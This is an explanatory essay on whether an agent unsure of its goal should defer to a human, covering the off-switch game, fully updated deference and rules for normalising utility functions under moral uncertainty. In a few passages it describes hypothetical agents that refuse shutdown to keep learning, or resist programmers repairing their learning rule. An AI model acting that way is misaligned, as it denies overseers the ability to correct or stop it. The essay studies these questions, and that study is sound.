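# Whether an agent unsure which utility function is right should defer to a human optimiser

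## The choice between a compromise and handing over the decision

An agent that acts for somebody else often has to act before it knows what that person wants. Most of the literature on this question considers artificial agents, but the agent could also be a firm or a deputy. The agent can follow the single plan that best serves its various guesses about the right goal, or it can leave the decision to a human who knows the right goal and pursues only that. The human may be slower and have less money and worse machines. Whether the agent should still defer depends mostly on how much its guesses conflict and how much less the human can get done. The agent might also learn the right goal from the human and then act alone, which complicates the choice.

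The answer matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because an agent whose uncertainty gave it a reason to defer to a human would also have a reason not to interfere with its off switch.

### Paperclips, staples or thumbtacks

Suppose an agent runs a factory for a year. It knows the owner wants one kind of office supply and has no use for any other, but it is unsure whether she wants paperclips, staples or thumbtacks.

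A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In this example, the agent has three *candidates*, which are utility functions it thinks may be right. The first gives one point for each box of paperclips and nothing for anything else, and the other two do the same for staples and for thumbtacks. The agent's *credence* in a candidate is the probability it gives to that candidate being right. The agent has found an old order for paperclips, so its credence is 0.4 for paperclips and 0.3 for each of the other two.

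A *policy* is a plan for what to do in every possible situation. "Make staples all year" is a policy, and so is "make staples until the owner complains, then switch to thumbtacks".

To compare policies whose results are uncertain, the agent uses *expected utility*: it multiplies the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result and adds up. A rushed schedule that yields 120 boxes half the time, and 60 when the machines jam, has an expected yield of 90. A steady schedule that always yields 100 is better. The agent can treat doubt about the goal in the same way as doubt about the machines. It works out how well a policy π does under each candidate, weights the results by its credences and adds them:

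EU(π) = 0.4 × u_paperclips(π) + 0.3 × u_staples(π) + 0.3 × u_thumbtacks(π)

Armstrong (2015) gives the general version in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. His agent sums over every possible world, and within each world it weights each candidate utility function by the probability that the function is right *in that world*. The weights depend on the world because the agent should have different credences if its owner has said "staples" than if she has said nothing.

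The sum also assumes that a box of staples, if staples are right, is worth exactly as much as a box of paperclips, if paperclips are right. The candidate utility functions don't guarantee this. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*, multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves its preferences unchanged, so the agent needs some normalisation (a rescaling that makes the candidates' numbers addable) before the total means anything. The factory example normalises by giving every box the same value.

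### The options

The factory can make 100 boxes in the year, all of one kind or mixed. If the agent shuts itself down, the owner has to work the line by hand and makes only 60. If the agent stops to ask her what she wants, the lost time reduces production by, say, 5 boxes.

| Policy | Paperclips right (0.4) | Staples right (0.3) | Thumbtacks right (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the likeliest candidate | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
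| Split production evenly | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Defer to the owner | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask the owner, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Backing the likeliest candidate, paperclips, carries a 60% chance that every box is useless. The even split avoids that risk but, on these numbers, yields slightly fewer useful boxes on average, because each box the agent switches from paperclips to staples has a 0.3 chance of being useful instead of 0.4. As long as every box counts the same, the *compromise policy*, the single policy that the agent chooses by combining all the candidates, is therefore "all paperclips".

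Mixing pays when the first boxes matter more than the later ones. If a third of the factory's output would already give the owner 60 of the 100 points, the even split yields 60 whichever item is right, against 40 for paperclips alone. (A mix that leans slightly towards paperclips does better still.)

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). His agent starts with three equally likely theories, that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves two theories. The agent could ignore the evidence, pick one of the remaining theories, make half of each product, or let the programmer turn it off and leave humans to pursue their goals themselves. Picking one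 theory gives a 50% chance of achieving all the possible value, and mixing achieves half of it for certain, so the two have the same expected value. Leaving it to humans is better than both if they would achieve more than half of the possible value. Alexander then adds a fifth option, which causes most of the trouble. The agent could refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory.

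### Why poorer tools can be enough

In the table, the owner has 60% of the agent's productive power but still does better than the agent can without consulting her, because all of her boxes contain the right thing. The agent makes 100 boxes, but even under its best plan, only 40 of them are useful on average.

So she needs to make more than 40 boxes to beat the all-paperclips policy. To beat the even split, she needs to make more than 33, however quickly extra boxes lose value, because the split produces only 33 boxes of the right item, whichever item that is. An owner who could make only 20 boxes would do worse than both policies, so an agent working for her should keep the factory running.

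The case for deferring to her depends on her knowledge. Suppose she had the same hand-worked line but chose the product by rolling a die. She would pick the right item a third of the time, her expected score would be 20, and the agent would have no reason to hand over the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states that an agent has a reason to defer when it is uncertain about the other party's preferences and that party is effective at choosing in line with them. The case for deferring fails if either condition is missing.

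A less obvious requirement is that the candidate utility functions conflict. If the factory could make an all-purpose fastener that the owner would accept as 90% as good as any of the three, the agent could score 90 without knowing anything more, and deferring to an owner who would make only 60 boxes would be worse.

On the other hand, 60 may be too low an estimate of what the owner can do. After shutting the agent down, she might repair it, give it better instructions and switch it back on. In that case, the agent is comparing itself with the owner plus an improved agent.

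### The sealed envelope

An example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) helps distinguish the agent's goal from its beliefs about that goal. An AI has the final goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope", and the envelope is sealed. The AI cannot at first know what is written inside, but it can form hypotheses and assign them probabilities. In Alexander's version, the envelope is in a safe deposit box, and the agent is told to live so as to maximise whatever is written there.

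By contrast, an agent built simply to make paperclips has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it when she decides she wants staples, because reprogramming would lead to fewer paperclips. If the owner tells the envelope agent that the sheet says staples, it learns something about the goal it already had and switches to making them.

An agent unsure which utility function is right also has a reason to investigate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes an agent that imagines one utility function being drawn at random according to its credences, with its score depending only on that function. Learning which function was drawn is then very valuable to the agent, so designers don't need to give it a separate preference for discovery.

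If an agent can learn nothing further about its objective, though, it behaves exactly as if the average of its candidate objectives were its one known objective, a standard result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall. An unsure agent alone in the factory makes the same things as a confident agent that values paperclips at 0.4 a box and the rest at 0.3. Uncertainty about its goal therefore leads an agent to defer only if it can learn about that goal from a person's choices.

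Deferring here means giving the factory to someone who has read the sheet, while asking means getting her to read it out. Asking looks far better in the table, 95 against 60. One reason to defer anyway is that she may be unable to read the sheet out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human acts, at least roughly, on a utility function that she cannot correctly write down. She would know the right product when she saw it but could not specify it. Another reason is that the agent may be able to influence the answer by how it asks. Where neither obstacle applies, the agent can learn everything the owner has to teach and then has no further reason to defer. This problem is called *fully updated deference*.

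### What it means for the human to know

So far, which utility function is right has been a fact about the owner. The same arithmetic can also describe an agent that is unsure which moral theory is true, but "the human knows" means something different in that case.

The first case is the owner's wishes. Staples are right because she wants them. She knows this if she would make staples when running the factory herself, even if she can't explain it. Alexander gives an example in which a person's actions show what she knows. A babysitting robot has instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays, but the park is on fire and the mother is barricading the door. A robot that aims at her wishes, and reads her actions as evidence about them, stays at home.

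Even here, it is hard to say that the owner "knows" the right utility function, since people do not really have utility functions. Alexander spent a day frowning at the keyboard while he wrote and rewrote an article, and he asks whether this means he prefers frowning and rewriting. People want things without wanting their consequences, and on bad days they want things they would otherwise disown. Somebody has to decide which of the owner's wishes count before we can say that she pursues the right utility function, and even then she may not pursue it every day.

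Now suppose the owner tells the agent to run the factory in whatever way is morally best. The factory has promised its steel to a school, but a hospital could do more good with it. The agent divides its credence between a theory that counts only total wellbeing and a theory that also forbids breaking promises. The owner thinks the promise should stand. Her opinion would settle a question about her own wishes, but on a moral question it is evidence at best, and she may be as unsure as the agent is. Saying that she knows the answer implies that her moral judgement is more accurate than the agent's, which is a much stronger claim than that she knows her own wishes, and much harder to check. Neither of them knows for certain which theory is right, though the owner has a hunch. If the hunch is good, she counts as a *human optimiser*, a person who knows the right candidate utility function (or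 at least knows it better than the agent does) and pursues only that.

An artificial agent's predicament depends on what its builders told it to look for. Armstrong uses "moral fact" to mean only a fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its morality, and he notes that an agent could ignore the true morality even if one existed. His formula also allows for an agent that is still uncertain after gathering all the morally relevant information. The last row of the table is not available to such an agent, so it must again choose between a compromise and deferring to the owner. If the owner is stuck with the same uncertainty, deferring to her has no advantage.

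Ignorance of fact is different from uncertainty about the utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that an agent could know the human's utility function exactly and still choose disastrously, because it lacks information that the human has. If the owner has heard that the river is about to flood the loading bay, the agent should listen to her, however sure it is about the staples.

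### Where the question came from

The problem grew out of proposals for *value learning*, which means building a machine that works out what to value instead of having programmers specify it. The motive, as Soares explains in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people) will act as it is programmed to, and its programming may poorly match what people intended. Armstrong credits a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey with the idea that an agent might learn moral facts by machine learning, much as it learns other facts. Early in its learning, such an agent has several candidate utility functions.

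Soares, Fallenstein and their co-authors did not think this uncertainty would ensure *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. In a 2015 paper, they granted that an uncertain agent may appear to change its preferences as it learns, but they argued that it will resist any attempt by the programmers to repair the rule by which it learns. If the programmers discover that they gave the agent bad instructions for guessing what is in the envelope, the agent will keep following those instructions and see no reason to let anyone revise them.

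The off-switch game of the following year, a simple model in which a robot decides whether to leave a human able to switch it off, formalised the optimistic case. Neth (2025) gives two reasons why such an agent might still not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer. Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, debated whether such an agent would defer in replies that Alexander published. Alexander thinks they disagree about whether the agent could end up with a mistaken view of what humans want that nothing could correct.

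Moral philosophers study a similar problem, which they call *moral uncertainty*: how a person should act when she gives some credence to several moral theories. One answer is to weight the value each theory assigns to an act by her credence in that theory, then choose the act with the highest total. This is the same sum that the factory agent computes. But a theory that counts wellbeing and a theory that forbids breaking promises have no common unit like the box of staples, so philosophers had difficulty with the sum from the start.

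## Putting the candidates on one scale

The sum of credence times utility causes trouble even in the factory, which has an obvious unit. Suppose the agent scores its staples candidate at two points per box instead of one. This doesn't change how the candidate ranks outcomes, but a year of staples now scores 0.3 × 200 = 60, while a year of paperclips still scores 40, so the agent changes product.

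Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change how the policies rank, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Multiplying a candidate by a constant changes how much its gains count against gains under the others. One gain can be twice as large as another within a single utility function, but comparing gains across two functions makes no sense until somebody has picked the multipliers. The credences can't determine those multipliers, because they measure how likely a candidate is to be right, not how much is at stake if it is.

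### Average, total and exponential utilitarianism

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong shows how badly the plain sum can go wrong with moral theories. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by total wellbeing. His agent has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. It can fill an otherwise empty universe with one person at wellbeing 2 or with a thousand people at wellbeing 1.

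- One person: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2
- A thousand people: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

The agent creates the thousand people, although it is nearly sure of a theory on which that is the worse choice.

Armstrong then lets the agent also create ten thousand people with wellbeing 0.000001 each, and gives it a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of one per cent in "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, that multiplier has over 3,000 digits. Multiplying it by the tiny wellbeing and credence still leaves an enormous number, so the agent chooses to create ten thousand barely worthwhile lives because of a theory it considers almost certainly false.

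These results depend on an unstated choice to give a one-person world the same number on the average and total views. Dividing the total view's numbers by 1,000 leaves the theory unchanged, but the one-person world now wins by about 1.98 to 1.00. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the general point in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If the two views agree about one-person worlds, the total view decides almost every real choice about population, even for someone who thinks that view unlikely. The average view decides almost all of these choices if the two views agree instead about differences between worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

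### Rules for choosing the multipliers

Armstrong had worked with the same three researchers on a rule that would scale each candidate without using the other candidates or the credences. Bargaining rules, by contrast, set the scales together. He first calculates the expected utility, under the candidate, of every policy open to the agent. Most of the rules also need a weight for each policy to define "the average policy". If the list of policies is finite, the simplest choice is to weight them equally.

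- *Min-max* normalisation sets the gap between the best and the worst policy to 1.
- *Mean-max* sets the gap between the best policy and the average to 1.
- *Variance* normalisation sets the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, to 1. In practice, the agent divides by the square root of the variance, the standard deviation.
- *Mean-difference* normalisation sets the average gap between two policies drawn at random to 1.

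A candidate that gives every policy the same score drops out, since nothing the agent does could matter under it.

Under any of these rules, the agent in the utilitarian example creates the single person. Under min-max, the three options score about 0.99, 0.505 and nearly 0.

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of the rules as the most utility you would give up for a better outcome. The min-max gap is the most you would give up to take over a decision from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite of what you want. The mean-max gap is the most you would give up to take over from somebody choosing at random. For mean difference, chance draws two outcomes and you give up utility to move from the worse to the better. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it squares the utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* points out that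 the mean-max gap is also what an agent wholly ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it, since without that knowledge it could only act at random.

Armstrong finds mean-max the most appealing rule, because the job of an agent with one goal is to move the outcome from random to best. He sees less reason for min-max to depend on the worst possible policy, which no sensible agent would follow.

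### Four policies

The choice of rule can change the decision even with two candidates and four policies.

| Candidate | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v (credence 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only policy a scores well under u, while every other policy scores well under v. The agent divides each utility function by its spread before applying the credences, and each rule measures spread differently. Mean-max subtracts the average score from the best score. For u, the best score is 1 and the average is 0.25, so the spread is 0.75. For v, the best score is also 1 but the average is 0.675, so the spread is 0.325.

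| Rule | Spread of u | Spread of v | Total for a | Total for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | a |
| Mean-max | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.80 | 1.23 | b |
| Variance | 0.433 | 0.396 | 1.39 | 1.01 | a |
| Mean difference | 0.375 | 0.388 | 1.60 | 1.03 | a |

(Policies c and d never win, because b does better under v and no worse under u. Totals are comparable only along a row.)

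Mean-max differs from the other three rules because a random choice already does well under v. The agent divides v by the small gain still available over a random choice, so each point of v counts for more. The agent would therefore need a credence in u of about 70% to choose option a under mean-max, compared with roughly 50% under the others.

### Opposites, duplicates and the colour of the ink

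Suppose the agent considers −v, the opposite of v. It seems odd to give a function and its opposite different weights, since they differ only in direction. Min-max, variance and mean difference all give v and −v the same weight, but mean-max multiplies v by 3.08 and −v by only 1.48. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject mean-max for this reason. They call functions like v, with most options near the top and a few far below, "Top-Heavy", and they see no reason to favour them over their opposites. They also reject the reverse rule, which uses the gap between the average and the worst option, because it favours the opposites.

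Duplicate policies are a problem for every rule here except min-max. Suppose a is split into two versions, one that starts the machine with the left button and one with the right, and both candidates score them the same. With five policies on the list, the average of u rises to 0.4 and the average of v falls to 0.54. Under mean-max, the total for a becomes 1.00 and the total for b becomes 0.87, so the agent switches from b to a. Variance normalisation also changes the relative weight of the two candidates, but only slightly, and a keeps its lead. Min-max is unaffected because a copy can't change the best or worst score. The failure is less serious if the agent has a principled weighting over policies, as Armstrong allows, because it could then split a's weight between the two versions.

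But that weighting is hard to choose. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong lists the difficulties with a "random policy". The term might mean picking outputs at random or picking outcomes at random. One option may lead to twenty further choices and another to none. The random policy also includes acts that are senseless under every candidate.

He proposes replacing it with a *random dictator* policy, which draws one candidate according to the credences and then follows the best policy for that candidate. The agent scales each candidate by the gap between its own best policy and the random dictator. Neither duplicates nor anything that is bad under every candidate affects the scale. However, the method counts the credences twice, which gives likely candidates too much weight. In the four-policy case, the random dictator follows a 60% of the time, which leaves a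 gap of 0.4 for u and 0.6 for v. Dividing by the gaps and then multiplying by the credences gives a total of 1.5 for a and 0.67 for b. The ratio of these totals is 2.25 to 1, the square of the 1.5 to 1 ratio between the credences for u and v. Armstrong noticed the double counting but didn't find a clean fix.

Irrelevant distinctions cause trouble for variance and mean difference. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two orders the factory receives. How the agent handles the first order matters almost only under u, and how it handles the second matters almost only under v. The agent can handle either order carefully or carelessly, and one way is worth 1 and the other 0 under the candidate concerned, so the two candidates have the same variance. Now suppose the second order is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and the agent sees the ink before it acts. The ink is irrelevant under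 every candidate, but it makes new policies possible, such as "careful if blue, careless if black". These have middling scores under v and pull v's scores towards the average, so v's variance halves and its multiplier rises by about 41%.

Min-max and mean-max pass this test because maxima, minima and means combine in proportion to the probabilities of the situations. Variance normalisation fails because variances combine in proportion to the squares of those probabilities. It would pass if the ink split every situation in the same way, since all variances would then shrink by the same factor. Armstrong considers the failure a big worry. An agent can hardly list every irrelevant thing it might notice before acting, such as whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder than expected.

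| Rule | Same weight for u and −u | Ignores duplicate policies | Ignores irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-max | no | no | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | no |
| Mean difference | yes | no | no |

Min-max, the crudest of the rules, has the best record. Armstrong still considers the joint work a failure in one sense, since no rule was better than the others in every way.

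### Irrelevant alternatives

All of these rules also lack *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the property that adding or removing an option nobody would choose does not change the choice among the rest.

Suppose the original four policies are joined by a fifth, e, "burn down the factory", which scores −1 under u and 0 under v. No agent using these rules would choose e, but adding it doubles the gap between the best and worst scores under u, so min-max normalisation halves u's weight. The total for a drops to 0.30 while b's stays at 0.40, so the agent switches from a to b. With variance normalisation, the agent still chooses a, by 0.95 to 0.90, but it switches to b if e scores −2 under u.

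This is also why Armstrong worries that min-max may invite extortion. Someone who can add a terrible option to the list can change what the agent does without carrying out the threat.

Armstrong notes that any normalisation that is independent of irrelevant alternatives must either be *dictatorial*, so that one candidate always decides, or sometimes fail to be *Pareto*. A rule is Pareto if the agent never passes over a policy that is better under some candidate and worse under none. The same result holds for any normalisation that is immune to lying. If the candidates were the reported preferences of several people, somebody could sometimes gain by exaggerating. Lying is less of a concern for a single agent with several guesses about its goal, since nobody is reporting those guesses. But adding or removing a policy can still change how the agent ranks the others, so it has to choose with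 some care which policies to include.

### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues judge the rules by a different standard, the *principle of equal say*, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They think min-max, which they call range normalisation, fails this standard badly.

In one example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining 1% is in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Min-max scaling gives both theories the same distance from best to worst. The absolutist theory sorts options into two clusters, permissible and forbidden, so lying takes her from the top of its scale to the bottom. On the utilitarian scale, saving her family covers only a tiny fraction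 of the distance. Under min-max scaling, she therefore must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory less power, because it shrinks theories with two clusters relative to theories with rare extremes.

Their formal case has two parts. In the geometric part, they treat a candidate's scores as coordinates, so u is the point (1, 0, 0, 0) in a four-dimensional space. Functions that give every option the same score lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on any choice. The further a function lies from that line, the more influence it has. The straight-line distance, which is 0.87 for u and 0.79 for v in the example, is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

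The result depends on using straight-line distance. If they measured distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument would lead to min-max. Adding up the differences in all the coordinates would lead to a rule based on average distance from the median. They accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct here, but point out that it is the only one of the three measures that treats all directions in the space equally.

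The other part borrows from voting theory. Suppose a theory gets a tiny amount of extra credence, and we know nothing about how the rest is divided. For any two options, the chance that the extra credence changes the decision is proportional to the gap between them under the theory. Making this chance, averaged over pairs of options, equal for all theories gives mean-difference normalisation. But by a theory's own standard, changing a decision about a million deaths matters more than changing one about a pinprick. Multiplying the chance of changing the decision by the value of changing it squares the gap, and averaging the squared gaps over pairs of options gives the variance (up to a constant factor).

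Each argument can lead to a different rule if one of its assumptions changes. Variance is the only rule that both can support, so it is a reasonable default for anyone who accepts equal say. The arguments don't prove that it is the right rule, and the authors call their conclusion tentative.

They also argue for fixing the scales once, across all the decisions the agent might face, because scaling afresh for each decision can make its choices cyclic. Suppose three theories have credences 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their rankings from best to worst are C, B, A; then A, C, B; then B, A, C. When only two options are available, every rule of this kind reduces to comparing the total credence in the theories that favour each one. The agent therefore picks B over A (with 70% of its credence), C over B (70%) and A over C (60%).

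Scaling each decision separately also makes it impossible for a choice about lying to matter a lot to a Kantian and only a little to a utilitarian. So Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors average the variance over possible decisions, weighting each by the probability the decision-maker gave it before seeing any evidence. This also seems to deal with the ink problem, because splitting one decision into two identical decisions, each half as probable, leaves the average variance unchanged.

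The drawback is that hardly anybody could calculate it. Its proponents reply that it is a criterion of what is right, not a procedure for finding it out, but somebody building the agent still needs a procedure. A commenter on Armstrong's original post argues for variance on practical grounds. An agent usually can't list all its policies but can sample them, and variance is easier to estimate from a sample than the best and worst cases are.

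A scale fixed in advance can also look wrong later. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* described an agent that sets its scales while unsure how large the universe is. The agent then devotes almost all of its effort to total utilitarianism if the universe turns out larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller. Armstrong suggested scaling separately for each possible size, but noted that this would give total utilitarianism *less* weight in large universes, and left the matter open.

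### The value of a dollar

Giving theories equal say also needs a defence as a goal. Theories, unlike people, can hardly be treated unfairly, and if little is at stake under a theory, perhaps its numbers should be small. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors report this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it is more clearly relevant where there is no fact about how theories compare, or where the decision-maker wants to stop one theory with huge stakes from dominating the decision.

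The objection is stronger when the candidates are guesses about what one person wants. The factory owner might pay five dollars for a box of paperclips if she wants paperclips, and ten for a box of staples if she wants staples. The agent would then have a reason to count a box of staples twice as much as a box of paperclips, and giving the candidates equal say would discard that information.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader proposes a rule of this sort, scaling the candidates so that an extra dollar is worth the same under each. Agents mostly make small changes to the world, so a scale based on small changes seems more sensible than one based on utopias and dystopias that will never happen. A theory under which dollars hardly matter would get a huge multiplier, and to reduce that multiplier the reader suggests using a small slice of everything the agent owns instead of cash.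 Armstrong objects that the value of one more dollar is a local fact, so two nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights.

The proposer then found a worse fault, a sign error. The proposer had assumed that a theory loses weight as it becomes better off, but it gains weight. Suppose the value of money under some theory is the logarithm of the dollars spent on it, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. At $50, an extra dollar is worth about 1/50 of a unit, and the rule multiplies the theory by 50. If its budget falls to $25, an extra dollar is worth about 1/25, and the multiplier falls to 25. With half the weight, the theory gets even less money, which reduces its weight again, until it has none. The proposer concluded that the rule still seemed sane for value learning but not for moral uncertainty. That seems right for the factory, at least if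 the agent reads the owner's prices once and doesn't recalculate them after each round of spending.

### Where zero lies

Adding a constant to a candidate utility function never changes which policy ranks highest, so the rules above work wherever zero is set. But a comparison between the agent and a human depends on the zero point if the human's ability is expressed as a fraction.

The factory owner makes 60 boxes to the agent's 100, but how effective she is relative to the agent depends on which boxes are counted. Counting only the boxes each makes, she is 60% as effective. If 100 boxes of the right product are already in the warehouse and are counted too, she ends the year with 160 boxes on her own and 200 with the agent, so she is 80% as effective. If a broken-down line would have produced 40 boxes with nobody in charge and those are subtracted, she adds 20 where the agent adds 60, so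 she is a third as effective.

A definition from Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, removes the ambiguity by fixing both ends. They study people who delegate decisions to machines, and they define a player's capability as the share it achieves of the gap between its worst and best available response:

capability = (achieved − worst) / (best − worst)

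Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change this fraction. The paper also shows that when all utilities are non-negative, the plain ratio of achieved to best utility is only an upper bound on capability. If the worst the owner with the broken-down line could do is 40 boxes, her plain ratio is 60% and her capability is 33%.

The zero point for measuring effectiveness could be the worst policy or, following mean-max, the average policy. The choice matters in the four-policy example if a human who knows whether u or v is right takes over and is "half as effective as the agent" would be if it knew too. Measured from the worst policy, she scores 0.5 whichever candidate is right. The agent's own best plan, a, has an expected score of 0.6, so it should keep control. Measured from the average policy, she gets halfway from 0.25 to 1 if u is right and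 halfway from 0.675 to 1 if v is right. Her expected score is then 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.8375 = 0.71, so the agent should defer. The candidates, credences and multipliers are the same in both cases, so anyone who states a deference threshold as a fraction also has to give its zero point.

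## Turning the candidates into a single policy

Once the agent has put its candidates on one scale, it still needs a rule for choosing a single policy. In the factory example, it multiplied each candidate's score by its credence in that candidate and added the results, but other rules can choose a different policy from the same credences and scales. In the formulas below, p_i is the agent's credence in candidate i, and u_i(π) is the expected score of policy π under that candidate.

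People who favour different rules disagree partly about what the candidates represent. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, separates disputes that have a true answer from clashes of preference. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a machine deciding for both of them should estimate how likely it is to be open. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no true answer, and the machine should look for a fair compromise. Robinson thinks it isn't obvious which treatment suits a moral dispute. The factory agent's case is easier because one of its candidates is right and the rest are wrong guesses, so it treats nobody unfairly if it makes no thumbtacks. A rule recommended for its fairness to every candidate therefore needs a different defence in this case.

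### Following the likeliest candidate

The simplest rule is to find the candidate k with the highest credence and choose the policy with the highest u_k(π). The agent never compares utilities across candidates, so it doesn't need to normalise them.

However, the answer depends on how finely the agent divides its list. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten slightly different versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version has only 9%, so she has to follow egoism, even if all ten versions forbid what it requires. Likewise, if the agent in the factory lists large and small paperclips as separate candidates with credence 0.2 each, staples and thumbtacks become the most probable candidates, at 0.3 each.

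She could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which doesn't depend on how she divides the theories. Newberry and Ord test this on Kira, who is ordering dinner. Kira has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, and permits only linguine with clams. She has 10% in a theory that counts all animals and permits only lentil curry, and 20% in a flat ban on pork, which permits the linguine and the curry. She would order the pie if she followed her most likely theory, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%.

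Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If only human welfare matters, Kira loses a little pleasure by ordering the curry, but if one of the other theories is right, ordering the pie means having a pig killed for her dinner or breaking an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord think a rule that accounted for the stakes would plausibly lead her to order the curry, which isn't seriously wrong under any of the theories.

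### The weighted sum

The factory agent's own rule does take account of stakes:

choose π to maximise Σ p_i × u_i(π)

The best argument for averaging the candidate utility functions, weighted by credence, is that it treats doubt about the goal exactly as expected utility treats doubt about the weather. Splitting a candidate into two identical ones also doesn't change the result, because their credences add up to the original credence.

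A theorem by John Harsanyi also supports adding the candidates' utilities, although he proved it for groups of people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent that acts for several parties. If the parties share beliefs about what each policy would lead to, every Pareto-optimal policy (one where no party can do better without another doing worse) maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

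The proof is mostly geometry. With two parties, each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility along the bottom and the other's up the side. The agent can also choose between two policies by tossing a coin with any bias, which gives it every point on the line between them. The available points therefore fill a region with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's upper-right edge. A straight line can always touch the region there without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

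An agent that never passes up a policy that is better by one candidate utility function and no worse by the others behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the candidates, but the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Using the agent's credences as the weights also requires treating the candidates as rival hypotheses, one of which is true.

The usual objection to the weighted sum is fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory determines the policy because its stakes are enormous, as exponential utilitarianism did in Armstrong's example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a more realistic case. Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, over a billion times the number of humans. Even her tiny credence that they can suffer leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. Normalising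 the candidates can prevent this. Under min-max scales, for example, a candidate with a credence of one in a million can change the total by at most a millionth.

The weighted sum can still be abrupt, because a slight lead in credence may be enough for one candidate to get everything.

### The left-or-right robot

Armstrong illustrates this with a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, it can move one square or stay put. One candidate gives a point for every turn on the left-hand square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right-hand square. The robot has 50.1% credence in "left" and 49.9% in "right", and it can't learn any more. To maximise the weighted sum, it goes left and stays there forever.

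This looks like a blunder, but Armstrong argues that it is optimal. Imagine somebody who wants the robot on the right and must approve a rule before anyone knows which candidate will turn out likelier. Under "follow the likelier one", she has an even chance of getting every turn or none, which averages half the turns. If the robot shuttled back and forth, it would cross the middle each time and spend only one turn in four on the right. She should take the gamble. (A robot that crossed over just once, halfway through a long run, would give her almost half the turns for certain, so sharing isn't always much worse.)

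Small changes to the candidate utility functions can make the extreme policy wrong. Suppose the value of a turn on a square declines very slowly, to 1/(log n + 1) once the robot has spent n turns there. If the robot also discounts later turns, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares, however lopsided its credences.

Options that are good under both candidates have a similar effect. If a new square is worth 0.7 a turn under "left" and 0.5 under "right", its weighted score is about 0.60, against 0.50 for the left-hand square, so the robot settles on the new square. If the new square is instead worth 1.5 under "left" and −0.1 under "right", it scores about 0.70, and the robot still goes there, although staying in the middle would be better under "right".

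The candidates may also differ in how easy they are to satisfy. An agent that gives some credence to "make people's lives flourish" and some to "raise the number in the flourishing register" will put its effort into raising the number, because that is easier. Armstrong thinks rescaling the candidates solves this but introduces some small distortions.

He is more worried that the right candidate may start with too little credence. The argument for the gamble assumed that each candidate was equally likely to come out ahead. If the agent's way of learning favours simple goals, and what people want is complicated, the right candidate will usually start with less credence than simpler ones or be missing from the list.

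### One budget, three candidates

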